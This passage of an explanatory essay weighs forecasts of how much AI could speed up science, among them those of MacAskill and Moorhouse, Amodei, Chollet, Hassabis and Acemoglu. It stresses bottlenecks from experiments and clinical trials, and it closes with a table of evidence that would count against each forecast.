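There are two ways to raise the limit on a cancer project's speed-up. If people are slow at handling samples, robots can replace them. If the cells are slow, AI can only reduce how often researchers wait for them, as in the example where better choices cut ten rounds of experiments to three. Reducing the slow tenth to 3% of the original work would raise the maximum speed-up from ten to about 33. So the weak-link argument doesn't rule out a speed-up of more than tenfold, but anyone who predicts one has to explain how the slow tenth would shrink.

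### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, contains the most detailed argument for a great acceleration. It begins with the growth of AI's research capacity in early 2025, when the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let AI companies run about 25 times as many copies of such a model each year as the year before. That is growth of about 2,400% a year, roughly 600 times the 4% annual growth in the number of human researchers.

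This difference has little effect while AI does only a small part of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it will become decisive once AI systems together contribute as much as all human researchers, which they expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs then stop growing, AI does not set off a software explosion, and other improvements slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

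They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold, and later round this to 1,000. Even 1,000 is slightly too low, since with their values of λ and β, a steady thousandfold rise over ten years gives about 80 years of progress. The difference hardly matters to their argument, because even the conservative scenario has effort rising ten-million-fold, which they calculate would produce over 300 years of progress.

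The estimate so far assumes that research needs only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that research also needs laboratory equipment, physical work and experiments that have to be done in order. They allow for this by requiring ten times as much effort, a 10,000-fold increase in total, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is still "more likely than not".

They do not derive the factor of ten. This kind of allowance is reasonable if enough extra thinking can replace experiments. With almost unlimited labour, for example, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of research to plan a single experiment and analyse its results. But if a project is already down to the fewest experiments that could settle its question, no amount of labour will shorten it further.

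They test this possibility with the logarithmic curve but leave out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In that calculation, a ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times as fast. They admit that "the case no longer seems clear" once the effect is included. The table above includes it, and progress falls to about 53 years in a decade, which is still more than five times the normal pace.

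Their other defence is that the forecast is about average progress. Medicine and particle physics could stand still, they say, while mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation made up the difference. If the fields that stood still normally accounted for a third of all progress, the other fields would have to advance 15 times as fast as usual to reach a century of progress in a decade. The forecast could therefore come true without a cure for pancreatic cancer, though most people would expect one from a hundred years of progress.

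### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Taken literally, this means a fivefold to twentyfold acceleration, with tenfold in the middle. MacAskill and Moorhouse's average could hold even without this field.

Amodei's main reason is that a few major discoveries, such as CRISPR, account for most of the field's progress and often come later than they could have. In *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Lockwood quotes him as saying that "a tiny number of researchers" make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill rather than random search. If a shortage of skill limits progress, millions of highly skilled AI systems should find the next tools much sooner. Amodei also thinks many of these discoveries are independent, so scientists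 could work on them at the same time.

The repeated success of some researchers is good evidence that researchers matter, but some of them also had the best equipment and students and the most money. AI could copy their judgement more easily than their laboratories. Pursuing ten independent discoveries at once takes about ten times as much laboratory work as pursuing one, unless AI chooses the experiments better or robots do more of them.

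Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because each project needs several rounds of experiments. The power curve includes no minimum time for a project, so it allows most of a century of progress in the first year if effort increases enough. Amodei's reasoning therefore implies that the curve must be wrong for biology over short periods.

Amodei's forecast period starts only when his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" exists. In 2024 he thought it might exist as early as 2026. Walker writes in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* that in February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident it would exist within ten years. If it arrived in 2036, his compressed century of biology could last until 2046 and still fit the forecast.

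### Chollet and steady progress

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the programming library Keras, argued that none of this acceleration would happen. He pointed out that science already improves its own tools and that research effort has grown exponentially, yet progress has been only linear. Physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, he wrote, and mathematics was not advancing much faster in 2017 than in 1920. He thought that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts inevitably become bottlenecks.

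In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky broadly accepted this account of recent science, but blamed bureaucracies for "shooting themselves in the foot". He added that human brains can't hold all that is known and that every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas an AI could copy its knowledge. He also argued that people deliberately get round bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing and did not run out of wheat in 1200.

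The wheat example shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but economic growth doesn't show that science has sped up. Bureaucracy doesn't explain why research also became much less productive at chip companies, which compete fiercely.

In his reply, Yudkowsky also made a rough estimate that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast but their computers didn't, progress in AI might speed up only 50-fold. If ordinary people used computers that were a thousand times as fast, progress would probably speed up at most fivefold. So he expected the parts that stayed slow to greatly limit the speedup, even in a field whose experiments run on computers.

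Chollet's observation is compatible with a future acceleration. In the idea production function, exponentially growing effort already yields steady progress, because the extra researchers offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. If effort began to grow fivefold a year instead of by 4%, the same equation predicts much faster progress, at least on the power curve. To rule out an acceleration, Chollet would need to show that the bottlenecks tighten as quickly as effort grows, however fast that is. In mathematics they do not seem to have done so, since AI produced hundreds of new results in 2026. His argument remains much stronger for fields in which researchers have to test answers by experiment or observation.

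### Other predictions

The heads of other AI companies have made bolder claims with less argument. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, quote Altman as predicting that anyone in 2035 should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone in 2025. Altman is forecasting intellectual capacity rather than scientific results. If the world's research effort rose eight-billion-fold overnight, a decade would bring about 530 years of progress on the power curve and 62 on the logarithmic one.

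Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years, MIT FutureTech reports. He also says that designing a drug takes ten years on average and billions of dollars, and that AI could perhaps reduce this to months or weeks. AI may be able to find a molecule that quickly, but the usual figure of ten years or more for a new drug includes trials in patients, and a trial that follows cancer patients for two years can't finish in weeks.

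Noah Smith expects the next few decades to be an amazing time for science. He argues that AI will let scientists turn new experimental results into theories at least ten times faster. His own examples suggest that this would save only a year or two. James Watson and Francis Crick took about a year to work out the structure of DNA after other scientists had gathered the data, and Max Planck needed a couple of years to explain the colours of light that hot objects give off. Smith's other arguments are stronger. AI can read the entire literature and combine ideas from distant fields, and companies can add researchers by building computers. He accepts that people may remain essential for some long-term conceptual thinking, but he would bet against this lasting much longer.

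Among economists, Daron Acemoglu is at the other extreme. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. He left out changes to science because he thought large ones were unlikely in that time. Agrawal and colleagues think he could still be right, since experiments and clinical trials may hold back the whole process for a long time.

Their own model divides research into choosing questions, forming ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, and multiplies the productivity of the four stages. If AI doubled productivity in the first three stages and left the fourth unchanged, science would go eight times as fast. This is a larger speedup than a weak-link model would predict, because a better design makes each test more likely to succeed and so reduces the number of tests needed. But this reduction has a limit. If one in ten drugs that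 enter human trials works, perfect choices could raise the number of successes per trial at most tenfold.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of expert opinion, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after that point, and an 80% chance that it would be after thirty years. These medians had hardly changed since 2016. They suggest that most AI researchers expect a large acceleration, but not an immediate one. However, the respondents are experts on AI, not on how long it takes to test a drug, and they answered in 2023, before most of the progress described here.

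### How each forecast could fail

The table lists the main forecasts. Its last column suggests evidence that would count against each one.

| Forecast | Implied speed-up | Assumption about experiments | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | At least 10 times, averaged over all technology | Ten times as much thinking makes up for slow experiments | AI research effort rises 10,000-fold in a decade, but technology advances by only 20 or 30 normal years |
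| Amodei | About 5 to 20 times in biology and medicine | Each project needs some rounds, but many projects can run at once | Several years after AI surpasses top biologists, major new methods still appear about once a year |
| Hassabis | Roughly 20 to 500 times for designing a drug | Computers can do most of the design work | Molecules designed by AI still need years of laboratory work before trials |
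| Altman | None stated, but AI discovers "all of physics" | None stated | Superintelligent systems still can't choose between theories without a new instrument |
| Smith | Ten times or more for turning results into theories | Theory is a short but important part of the cycle | Theories multiply, but confirmed discoveries do not |
| Jones and Tonetti | Economic growth of 2.5% a year by 2075, or runaway growth around 2060 | Human tasks slow research as much as the rest of the economy | Growth stays well above 3% for years while people still do many essential tasks |
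| Acemoglu | Almost none by 2034 | Large changes to science take longer than ten years | AI clearly raises total factor productivity by more than 0.55% before then |
| Chollet | None beyond the present steady pace | Bottlenecks tighten as tools improve | Several experimental fields speed up for years |
| Survey of AI researchers | Dramatically faster, with a 20% chance within 2 years and 80% within 30 | The question did not specify any | No single outcome, because the forecast gives several outcomes a real chance |

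Biologists would notice within a few years if important new methods were arriving ten times as often, but productivity statistics would take much longer to reflect the change. A cancer drug affects those statistics only after patients have taken it and gone back to work, and a cure for someone who has already retired may hardly affect them at all.
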